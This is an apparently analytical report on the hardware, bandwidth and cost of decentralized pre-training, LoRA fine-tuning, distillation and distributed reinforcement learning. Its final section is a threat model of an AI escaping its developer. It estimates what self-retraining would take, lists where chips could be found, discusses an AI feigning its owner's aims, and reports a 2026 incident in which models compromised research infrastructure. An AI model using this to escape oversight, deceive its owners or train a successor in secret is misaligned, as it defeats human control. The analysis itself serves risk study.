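Every participant also needed enough memory for a whole replica. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B's parameters, gradients and optimizer state take up 1.15 terabytes, while eight B200s hold 1.44. The record of unsent updates needs additional space, so the software moved it to the server's ordinary memory during training and swapped it with the optimizer state during exchanges. A 72-billion-parameter model was therefore close to the limit for one node without heavier offloading. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would take up 10.7 terabytes and need eight such nodes per replica, with fast links between them. Adding more participants would not have allowed a larger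 model, because each would still have needed to hold all of it.

### Splitting one model between sites

Pipeline parallelism avoids this limit by giving each site only some of the layers, but the sites must then exchange activations for every microbatch instead of once every 20 minutes. Pluralis Research, an American-Australian company, tested a way to do this on an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that a text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of activations at each boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

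Pluralis reduces this about 100-fold by restricting what the layers can produce. Normally, a layer describes each token with 5,120 numbers that can vary independently. In Pluralis-8B, every layer's contribution has to be a combination of a much smaller number of fixed patterns, k. A site then needs to send only k numbers per token:

sent = (X − E) × U

X holds the activations, E the parts that both sites already know, and U the fixed patterns. The next site recovers X exactly by reversing the calculation:

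X = sent × Uᵀ + E

Several nodes hold copies of each stage, and these copies also have to be kept synchronized. Every few steps, the nodes sharing a stage average a random 5% of their parameters in the background. Each node keeps training during the exchange, so it updates its current parameters by adding only the difference between the average and the values it sent. This preserves the training it did in the meantime.

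The run used 330 contributed nodes, most with consumer GPUs, plus some nodes operated by Pluralis. It lasted 40 days and covered 500 billion tokens. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same rated computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a central H100 cluster, and the final loss was close to that of a centrally trained model.

This is the best evidence so far that consumer hardware can train a useful language model over the internet, but the run used little computation. About 19 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done its 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in the same 40 days. Renting them at October's median advertised price would have cost about $64,000. Participants also needed better connections than most homes have. Pluralis required 200 megabits a second in each direction after many more exchanges failed in tests at 50 and 100.

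Chips spend relatively less time communicating when they train a larger model, because as layers get wider, arithmetic grows with the square of the width while activations grow only in proportion to it. But a single layer may not fit on one card. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 has about 11 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each take up 176 GB, or the memory of six RTX 5090s. The layer would have to be split between homes, which requires more frequent exchanges, or rely on ordinary memory, which is much slower.

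A network could also combine both kinds of participant, as in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* by Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), where well-equipped sites hold full replicas of the model and each group of weaker sites shares one through a compressed pipeline. On a 512-million-parameter model, cutting activation traffic by 87.5% raised the loss by 3.8% when every replica was compressed and by 3.3% when only half were. At 99% compression, the increases were 8.1% and 7.4%. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second could keep the chips busy over 97% of the time, but the researchers did not train a model that size.

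### Penalties from more participants

Low-communication training becomes less efficient as the number of replicas grows. Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism, using the same amount of data. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was.

| Replicas | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.3% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
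| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% | not tested |

With one replica, DiLoCo does slightly better than ordinary training because its outer momentum helps even without other replicas. The penalty for adding replicas shrinks as models grow, although with four replicas it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. The researchers did not tune the settings for the largest model directly, which may explain the exception.

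Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. Charles and colleagues fit their results with

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. To cancel out the effect of more replicas, N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118. Training data grow with the model in these experiments, so computation grows with the square of N, or M^0.236. By this formula, eight replicas need about 1.6 times as much computation as one, 20 need twice as much, and 10,000 need nearly nine times as much. Epoch AI made a similar estimate of 1.5 times for eight replicas and 6 times for 10,000. Both figures for 10,000 are rough, because the experiments stopped at eight.

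Adding replicas would also increase the share of time spent on communication. In the same experiments, the best total batch size grew only in proportion to M^0.34. With 1,000 replicas, it would be about ten times as large as with one, so each replica would process about 1% as much text per step. The replicas would finish their steps sooner, but their updates would be just as large.

Slow or unreliable participants can delay everyone else, because DiLoCo normally waits for every replica at the end of a round. Koneputugodage and colleagues replace some of this waiting with gossip, in which replicas average their parameters in random pairs. Averaging once in pairs roughly halves the squared distance between the replicas and their average. If a connection fails, the exchange continues, but the replicas end up less alike. The researchers tested this on models with up to about a billion parameters.

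Open networks also have to detect participants who submit useless or harmful updates. Covenant-72B's system checked whether a sample of updates reduced the model's loss. It also assigned each participant specific data to train on. If an update improved the model more on other data than on the assigned data, the system penalised the participant, since the update might be a copy of someone else's. The system scaled down unusually large updates so that no one participant could dominate.

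This screening left about 30% of the submitted work unused. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included. Part of that was deliberate, since the organisers wanted spare participants ready to replace any who left. Pluralis relies more on screening people before they join. A central service checks each node's hardware, connection and software, assigns it to a stage and can later refuse to renew its access. Both projects were open to strangers but still needed some central control.

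### Training across a company's own data centres

Large companies have other reasons to train across several sites. They may not be able to get enough electricity in one place, or they may want a run to continue when part of it fails. They control all the hardware, so they don't need to guard against dishonest participants, and they can build their own network links.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is designed mainly to handle failures. It divides a run into independent groups of chips called learners. A central program combines updates from whichever learners are ready, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. The program can wait briefly for slower learners without making any learner stop training. A learner that fails can copy the current model from another and rejoin.

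Google simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would have if each failed once a year on average. Eight learners spent 88% of their capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could drop failed chips. Google also applied the simulated failures to real training runs of a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Average scores on text tests were nearly the same, at 69.8% and 69.7%. The largest model Google trained had 9 billion parameters.

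The method also handled two types of Google chip in one run, even though the slowest learners were at least 18% slower than the fastest. Waiting for all eight learners left 16% of the capacity unused. Combining updates after a short wait avoided this waste without lowering overall test scores.

With enough dedicated fibre, a company might not need low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP across 23 sites in the eastern United States, which together draw 10 gigawatts. The sites hold copies of a 72-trillion-parameter model and average their gradients at every update. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each update.

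Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel along the 4,800 km network. Sending 16-bit gradients for the whole model takes about another 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6 million gigabits a second. The exchange therefore adds less than 5% to training time. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the fibre and switches at $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Shorter versions of this already exist. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. SpaceX has had difficulty linking Colossus 1 to other sites, which suggests that the engineering may be harder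 than the cost estimate implies. These links don't help people who have only an internet connection. Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit business connection could exchange gradients in under a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters.

### How large internet training could become

Researchers have disagreed about whether training over the internet could ever produce a frontier model. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that doing so on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. He argued that every connection adds a delay, and that training larger models requires moving more data over links with limited bandwidth. At the time, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters.

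Alexander Long of Pluralis took the opposite view in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), arguing that decentralized training faced no fundamental technical barrier. He pointed out that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 GB in 16-bit numbers, so many consumer devices could hold it. He also argued that cost mattered less than the size of model a network could train. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, which he took as evidence that payments could attract more computing power than any one company controlled.

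Later training runs support Long on bandwidth. Covenant-72B exchanged updates only about once every 20 minutes, so delays of a fraction of a second didn't matter, and compression kept the updates small. But Erdil was talking about frontier models on ordinary computers, and no one has come close to training one that way. Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer GPUs, but with less than 1% of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3.

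Long's comparison with Bitcoin is weaker. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that cannot train AI models, so a training network would have to attract different hardware. Owners of suitable chips can also rent them to AI companies. At late-November prices, a node with eight B200s could earn about $76 an hour, so a training network would have to offer a similar amount. Volunteers may accept less, but Long notes that the largest volunteer computing project peaked at about a hundredth of the capacity Meta planned to buy in 2024.

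Epoch AI took a position between the two in December 2025. It concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to limit internet training soon, but that no network was likely to gather enough computing power to reach the frontier this decade. The largest internet training runs then used about one-thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

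To judge whether that growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A training network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, six times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money could buy a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these examples, Epoch AI estimated that training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It suggested that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, networks would grow that much in about one to three years, even allowing for longer runs.

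One of Epoch AI's figures may overstate the starting point. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre's speed. Covenant-72B's batch size and timing imply about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ with 20 participants, or closer to 1/3,500. The lower figure also fits better with Epoch AI's estimate that matching Folding@home would require 30-fold growth.

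Growth has also slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, the same rate as frontier models. Covenant-72B appears to be the largest internet pre-training run so far, and Pluralis-8B, published in July 2026, used about an eighteenth as much computation. If internet training keeps growing no faster than frontier training, the gap of 1,000-fold or more between them will not close.

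## Changing a model without retraining it in full

Someone who has a model's weights can change what it does with far less hardware and data than pre-training takes. The methods that need the least computing power train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged. Others update every parameter, but on much less data than pre-training used.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each of the model's weight matrices, W, and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

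W′ = W + γ × B × A

If W is an n-by-n matrix, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The developer chooses the rank, r, which is usually between 1 and a few hundred. The scaling factor, γ, is fixed. Training changes only B and A, so for each weight matrix it adjusts 2 × n × r parameters instead of n². At rank 16, a square matrix as wide as Llama-405B's layers (16,384) has 524,000 trainable parameters instead of 268 million, or 0.2% as many.

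LoRA also saves some arithmetic, because the backward pass computes corrections only for B and A, not for all of W. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, puts LoRA's total at slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning.

The memory saving is much larger, because the chips store gradients and optimizer state only for B and A, together known as the adapter. Developers can save more memory by compressing the frozen weights, typically to 4 bits each, and training a higher-precision adapter on top. The chips decompress the weights when they use them, so compression doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

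### Memory for a trillion-parameter model

Some open models now have a trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion and uses 32 billion per token, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The table shows what different jobs would take on a model that has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. It assumes 16 bytes for every trained parameter, an adapter with 1 billion parameters and 40% utilisation.

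| Job | Memory before activations | H100s needed to hold it | H100-hours of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on a 4-bit copy, 100 million tokens | 516 GB | 7 | 9 |
| LoRA on a 16-bit copy, 100 million tokens | 2,016 GB | 26 | 9 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 million tokens | 16,000 GB | 200 | 13 |
| Continued pre-training, 100 billion tokens | 16,000 GB | 200 | 13,000 |
| Pre-training from scratch, 14.8 trillion tokens | 16,000 GB | 200 | 2 million |

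At 4 bits, the weights take up 500 GB, so they fit on one node with eight H100s, which hold 640 GB. Four-bit formats also store scale factors for small blocks of weights, which can take up about 60 GB of the remaining 140 GB, and activations need space too.

A large adapter for a trillion-parameter model would not fit in the memory of eight H100s. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave every expert in two mixture-of-experts models a rank-64 adapter, which meant training 8% and 11% of the parameters. At those shares, the adapter for a trillion-parameter model would need 1.3 to 1.8 terabytes.

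Full fine-tuning on a small dataset takes little more arithmetic than LoRA. Training on the 100 million tokens would take about four minutes with 200 H100s. An operator needs that many chips only for their memory, and could use fewer with offloading, though training would be slower.

### How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. By that estimate, an adapter with 1 billion parameters could hold about 2 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data would be 7,400 times what the adapter could hold and 11 times what the full model could hold. A model doesn't have to memorise text to learn from it, so these figures overstate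 the capacity needed, but they show why LoRA suits fine-tuning better than pre-training.

Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity than supervised fine-tuning. A score that only records whether an attempt succeeded supplies at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt was. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning.

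Later comparisons mostly agree, though full fine-tuning has a small advantage. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. In reinforcement learning, *SRPO* (2026) reports that LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition while training 1.3% as many parameters and using about a third of the GPU memory.

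LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are similar. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. In a reinforcement-learning test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. Smaller changes can be an advantage. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA preserves more of what the model already knew.

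### Continued pre-training and distillation

Continued pre-training trains a finished model to predict more text, usually from one domain. At October's median advertised price, the 13,000 H100-hours in the table would cost a little under $50,000, if the customer could find 200 chips on one network.

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, turned Kimi K2.5 into a coding model called Composer 2. It continued pre-training all the parameters on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning. To test whether the continued pre-training helped, Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards afterwards.

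Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on a larger model's outputs. The costs are easy to estimate. Suppose a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 writes 1 billion tokens of worked answers, and a student with 32 billion parameters trains on them:

teacher: 2 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

student: 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At 10% utilisation for the teacher and 40% for the student, this comes to about 340 H100-hours, or $1,200. The cost is low because the student has already been pre-trained.

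The student usually remains weaker than its teacher. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, with a 32-billion-parameter student. The student scored 70% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79% for R1, 55% on a coding test, compared with 64%, and 65% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72%.

### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

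In each round of reinforcement learning, a trainer updates the parameters using the scores of many attempts. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt with others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ spread of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, and the machines doing it don't need to exchange data with one another. Each needs only enough memory to run the model, and it sends back only a small amount of text. The only large transfer is the updated weights. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep generating attempts with an older copy of the model while the new weights arrive. These attempts are still useful because their scores remain valid, but training can become unstable if the copy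 is too old.

Prime Intellect tested this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The company updated the model on its own trusted cluster, while volunteers' machines generated the attempts. More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI. According to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough to contribute. Together, those cards have 96 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the 16-bit model at about 64 GB but not to update all its parameters, which would take about 512 GB.

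Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 mathematics or coding problems. Sending out the 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average, and the trainer took about 22 minutes to do its part of each round. The volunteers therefore worked with weights at least two rounds old. In earlier tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds caused no visible harm.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as training. One reason is that the system discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, since every advantage was then zero. The system also had to check that volunteers had run the model, so each machine submitted a compact record of its calculations, and a trusted server recalculated a random sample.

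### Sending smaller updates

Researchers have since made the weight transfers much smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights don't change in a typical reinforcement-learning update. A weight w changes in this format only if the update is larger than roughly

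|w| ÷ 256

Each update to a weight is usually about the size of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000003, an update is large enough to change only weights smaller than about 0.0008 in the model's lower-precision copy. Updates too small to change a weight there accumulate in the trainer's 32-bit master copy until their total is large enough.

Sending only the changed weights cut each update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB, with no loss of accuracy. If the trainer sent an update every 50 seconds, the bandwidth needed to keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time would fall from 20 gigabits a second to 0.2. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction, of up to 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction would shorten INTELLECT-2's 14-minute transfer to about eight seconds.

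Home computers can help with reinforcement learning. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on attempts generated by 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto. A single B200 GPU did the training and sent the Macs new weights about every ten minutes. Compression cut each transfer from 9 GB to about 90 MB, which takes about seven seconds to send at 100 megabits a second.

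Cursor used the same approach to train Composer 2, a model more than 30 times as large as INTELLECT-2. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated attempts and downloaded each update from ordinary cloud storage. Compression reduced the updates to a few gigabytes, even though Cursor was training all 1.04 trillion parameters. Each attempt also needed its own virtual computer on which the model could edit and run code, which simple mathematics problems don't require. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these computers in each cluster.

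The trainer is harder to spread across separate sites. INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 updated their parameters in data centres, and *MOLT* (2026) used 256 GPUs for the updates alone on a 753-billion-parameter model. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their compression with DiLoCo to link several trainers, but this still needed about 2.6 gigabits a second for a 7-billion-parameter model. LoRA could reduce the memory the trainer needs to little more than the model needs to run, though Thinking Machines tested it in reinforcement learning only on models of about 8 billion parameters.

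### What these methods change

The largest measured gains are on tasks close to those used in training. In the table, each range for Composer 2 starts with Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's set-up and ends with the score Kimi K2.5's developer reported.

| Run | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| INTELLECT-2 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1% | 67.8% |
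| INTELLECT-2 | Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4% | 81.5% |
| Training with 14 Macs | Searching biomedical papers | 29% | 63% |
| Composer 2 | Cursor's own coding tasks | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Composer 2 | Public coding tasks (SWE-bench Multilingual) | 65.1–73.0% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2 | Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 47.3–50.8% | 61.7% |

INTELLECT-2's gains were small partly because its starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. It got slightly worse at following instructions, probably because it was trained only on mathematics and coding. Composer 2 improved most on tasks from Cursor's own engineers, in the same software it had trained with. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it barely beat the score Kimi's developer had reported.

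Training can also change a model's style and habits. Cursor rewarded its model for communicating clearly and penalised it for unnecessary work on easy requests. It had to add further rewards when the model developed new habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments. Fine-tuning on examples can change behaviour too, but O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes through the same data, quality stopped improving and the model became worse at following general instructions. People who have a model's weights can also alter its safety behaviour cheaply.

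Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it can already do. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count a success if any attempt works. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the success rate with 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model, while the rate with one attempt rose. Cursor found that both rates rose while it trained Composer 2. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it could not do before, however long it was allowed to think. The answer may depend on the tasks and the amount of training.

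### Where they fall short of pre-training

Reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed at least occasionally, because if every attempt at a problem fails, the scores give it nothing to learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested different ways to divide a fixed amount of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, using most of the computation for pre-training worked best, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weaker starting model. As budgets grew, giving reinforcement learning a larger share gave better results.

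*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pre-training the largest share of compute. In its theoretical model, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget, then falls. The experiments included models as small as 20 million parameters, so neither result establishes how a frontier developer should divide its compute.

Reinforcement learning can also take a lot of computation. Cursor used more computation for reinforcement learning on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, than was used to pre-train the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training, so the same number of operations could take about twice as many chip-hours.

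Cursor trained the same Kimi weights further to make its next model, Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the company and SpaceXAI were also training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computation.

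## Whether an AI outside human control could retrain itself

An AI that escaped from its developer would have its weights, but not the cluster that trained them. *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration* quotes a post in which Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, gives the rule of thumb that, for the near future, a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's own servers. A model running elsewhere would be hard to stop quickly, and nobody could be sure of finding every copy. Whether it could improve its weights depends on what kind of training it attempted and whose chips it used.

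### The hardware for each activity

An AI outside human control might run copies of itself, fine-tune itself, build a successor from existing weights or pre-train a new model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because it is one of the largest open models. It has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 103 billion of them for each token (AMD, 2026). Its weights, mostly stored as 4-bit numbers, take up 1.56 terabytes.

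The table estimates what each activity would take for a model of that size. It assumes 40% utilisation, 16 bytes per trained parameter and October's median advertised price of $3.53 per H100-hour. The LoRA adapter has 1 billion parameters.

| Activity | Chips needed | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy for a year | 32 H100s, or one server with eight larger chips | 280,000 | $990,000 |
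| Fine-tune with LoRA on 100 million tokens | Same as for running | 29 | $100 |
| Build a successor by continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens | 560 H100s | 43,000 | $150,000 |
| Pre-train a new model of the same size on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,048 H100s for 131 days | 6.4 million | $23 million |

The 32 H100s in the first row come from Hyperstack, a cloud provider that runs Kimi K3 on four of its nodes for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. The official minimum is one server with eight B300s. AMD also ran the model on one server with eight of its MI355X chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory, and checked it on 1,319 school mathematics problems. AMD's configuration accepted up to 64 requests at once, so one copy of the weights could support many agents, though long tasks would reduce that number. By AMD's estimates, the server has room for about six texts of a million tokens each.

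Smaller models need much less hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) estimates that running a 122-billion-parameter model costs $5 to $8 an hour on two H100s, and that running a model with about 30 billion parameters costs $1 to $2 an hour on one A100.

Updating every parameter to build a successor takes far more memory than LoRA. The parameters, gradients and optimizer state of a model as large as Kimi K3 would occupy 44 terabytes. Offloading to ordinary memory would reduce the number of chips needed but make training slower. At the speed Yang and colleagues reported for a 122-billion-parameter model on four H100s, continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens would take 106 days.

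The last row describes a new model below the frontier. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's upper figure for most of its 2026 models, would take about 32,000 H100s three months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) similarly estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

### Where it might find the hardware

The obstacles an AI would still face depend on which machines it uses. The table lists the main ones for rented machines, small machines scattered across the internet, a cluster supplied by a human ally or a state, and its developer's cluster.

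| Setting | Running and fine-tuning | Successor from existing weights | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Cost of hosting | Hundreds of chips on one network | Tens of thousands of chips, usually under a long contract |
| Scattered small machines | Memory and delays, for large models | Memory and slow links | Too little computing power, as well as slow links |
| Ally's or state's cluster | The ally's consent | The ally's consent and engineering skill | Size of the cluster, consent and skill |
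| Developer's own cluster | The developer's security and oversight | Security and oversight | Security and oversight, and competition for chips |

Single servers are easy to rent, but large clusters are scarce even for established organisations. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, cites limited access to fast GPUs and high upfront costs. Its developers responded by using several clouds and clusters. Even with $20 million to spend, Arcee took a long time to find its cluster. Customers also depend on the provider's technicians to replace failed servers.

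Kimi K3's weights would fill 49 gaming graphics cards with 32 GB each. If every card were in a different home and each transfer took 20 milliseconds, the transfers would add about a second per token. The network could work on many texts at once, but each would progress slowly. A model that fits on one machine avoids this delay.

Training reaches the memory limit at a smaller model size than inference does, since each site in a DiLoCo run holds a full copy of the model. A site with 32 H100s can run Kimi K3 but, without offloading, can train a model of only about 160 billion parameters, a seventeenth of Kimi K3's size. Splitting a model into a pipeline across sites relaxes this limit, but Pluralis-8B, the main demonstration on consumer GPUs, was a very small run. Scattered machines could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning, though updating a large model would still need a cluster.

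If an ally or a state supplied the cluster, the AI would not have to assemble the hardware, but it would be limited by the size of the cluster and the skill of the people running it. Huawei's site at Horinger, for example, has enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's, if Huawei's software were good enough. Barnett notes that states may keep large numbers of AI chips in military data centres, and that some may stockpile chips before any international restrictions begin.

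An AI in this position would not be fully outside human control, since its ally could cut off the power or take the chips back. The ally might be mistaken about what it was helping to build. Alexey Turchin, in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, considers an AI that pretends to share the aims of an AI company's owner. He expects this AI to have an advantage over one that escaped, because it could use the company's computing power and would not need to hide.

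The developer's own cluster already has the chips, fast links, tuned software and training data. Continued pre-training of a model like Kimi K3 on 100 billion tokens would use about as much compute as Colossus 2 can supply in two and a half minutes at full capacity, though no one could spread that job over the whole site. A frontier training run would use much more compute and would displace research or paying customers.

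Hardware barriers protect least when the cluster already exists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models compromised parts of its research infrastructure in July 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had already concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. That conclusion covers running copies but does not extend to training a successor.

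After the July incident, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warned in a blog post that, as things stand, the same kind of misalignment would launch recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs. One reader agreed that an AI could cause severe harm without a hidden long-term plan, but questioned how much can be learned about an eventual takeover from a single incident. An AI that started a training job inside its developer's cluster would face almost none of the hardware obstacles that an escaped AI would.

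### Whether an escaped AI would fall behind

Leike thought an escaped model would most likely be unable to compete in building better language models, because doing so would take many GPUs and world-class machine-learning skill. Its abilities would therefore become outdated, and it would lose influence as newer models appeared. He thought it might instead settle into some possibly criminal activity that paid its cloud bills, and could still do considerable harm.

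The growth of frontier training supports him. Suppose an escaped AI managed one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly ten times as much. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap would be about 50-fold after one year and 250-fold after two. Better algorithms would help the AI only as much as they helped everyone else, and less if leading developers kept some of them private.

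An AI's lack of technical skill is a weaker obstacle than it was. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University gave AI agents 20 tasks to speed up the software for training or running models. The tasks used up to 32 Nvidia or Ascend chips, and the agents could change anything from the overall system to individual chip instructions. In 66.2% of the results, the software ran more than 10% faster and still met quality requirements. However, the agents had trouble choosing a good strategy, and speeding up one component did not always speed up the whole job.

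Those agents started with working software and did not have to set up a cluster. Even the largest tasks used only a sixty-fourth as many chips as DeepSeek-V3's training. Agents have also mishandled about a fifth of the training-run checks in OpenAI's tests, so a long run would still be risky without people to step in.

The length of tasks that agents can complete is rising quickly, however. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that GPT-5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take skilled people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks lasting weeks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models in a different test with newer, harder tasks. If the length kept doubling every four months, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months.

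Leike argued that if a model could improve itself, its original owner could use the same ability, provided the owner could keep the improved models aligned. The owner would also have far more chips, so greater skill alone would not let an escaped AI catch up unless it found a way to train with much less hardware and the developers did not.

The argument concerns relative position, and an AI can become more dangerous while falling further behind. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The choice of figure matters enormously after two years:

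10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

10²⁶ ÷ 60² ≈ 2.8 × 10²² FLOP

The first run would occupy 2,048 H100s for more than five months, and the second would occupy one eight-chip node for about 100 days. Epoch AI's median estimate, threefold a year, is at the low end. If the high end is more accurate, hardware would delay an escaped AI from matching today's best models by only a few years, although the best models would have improved by then.

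### Hiding and training

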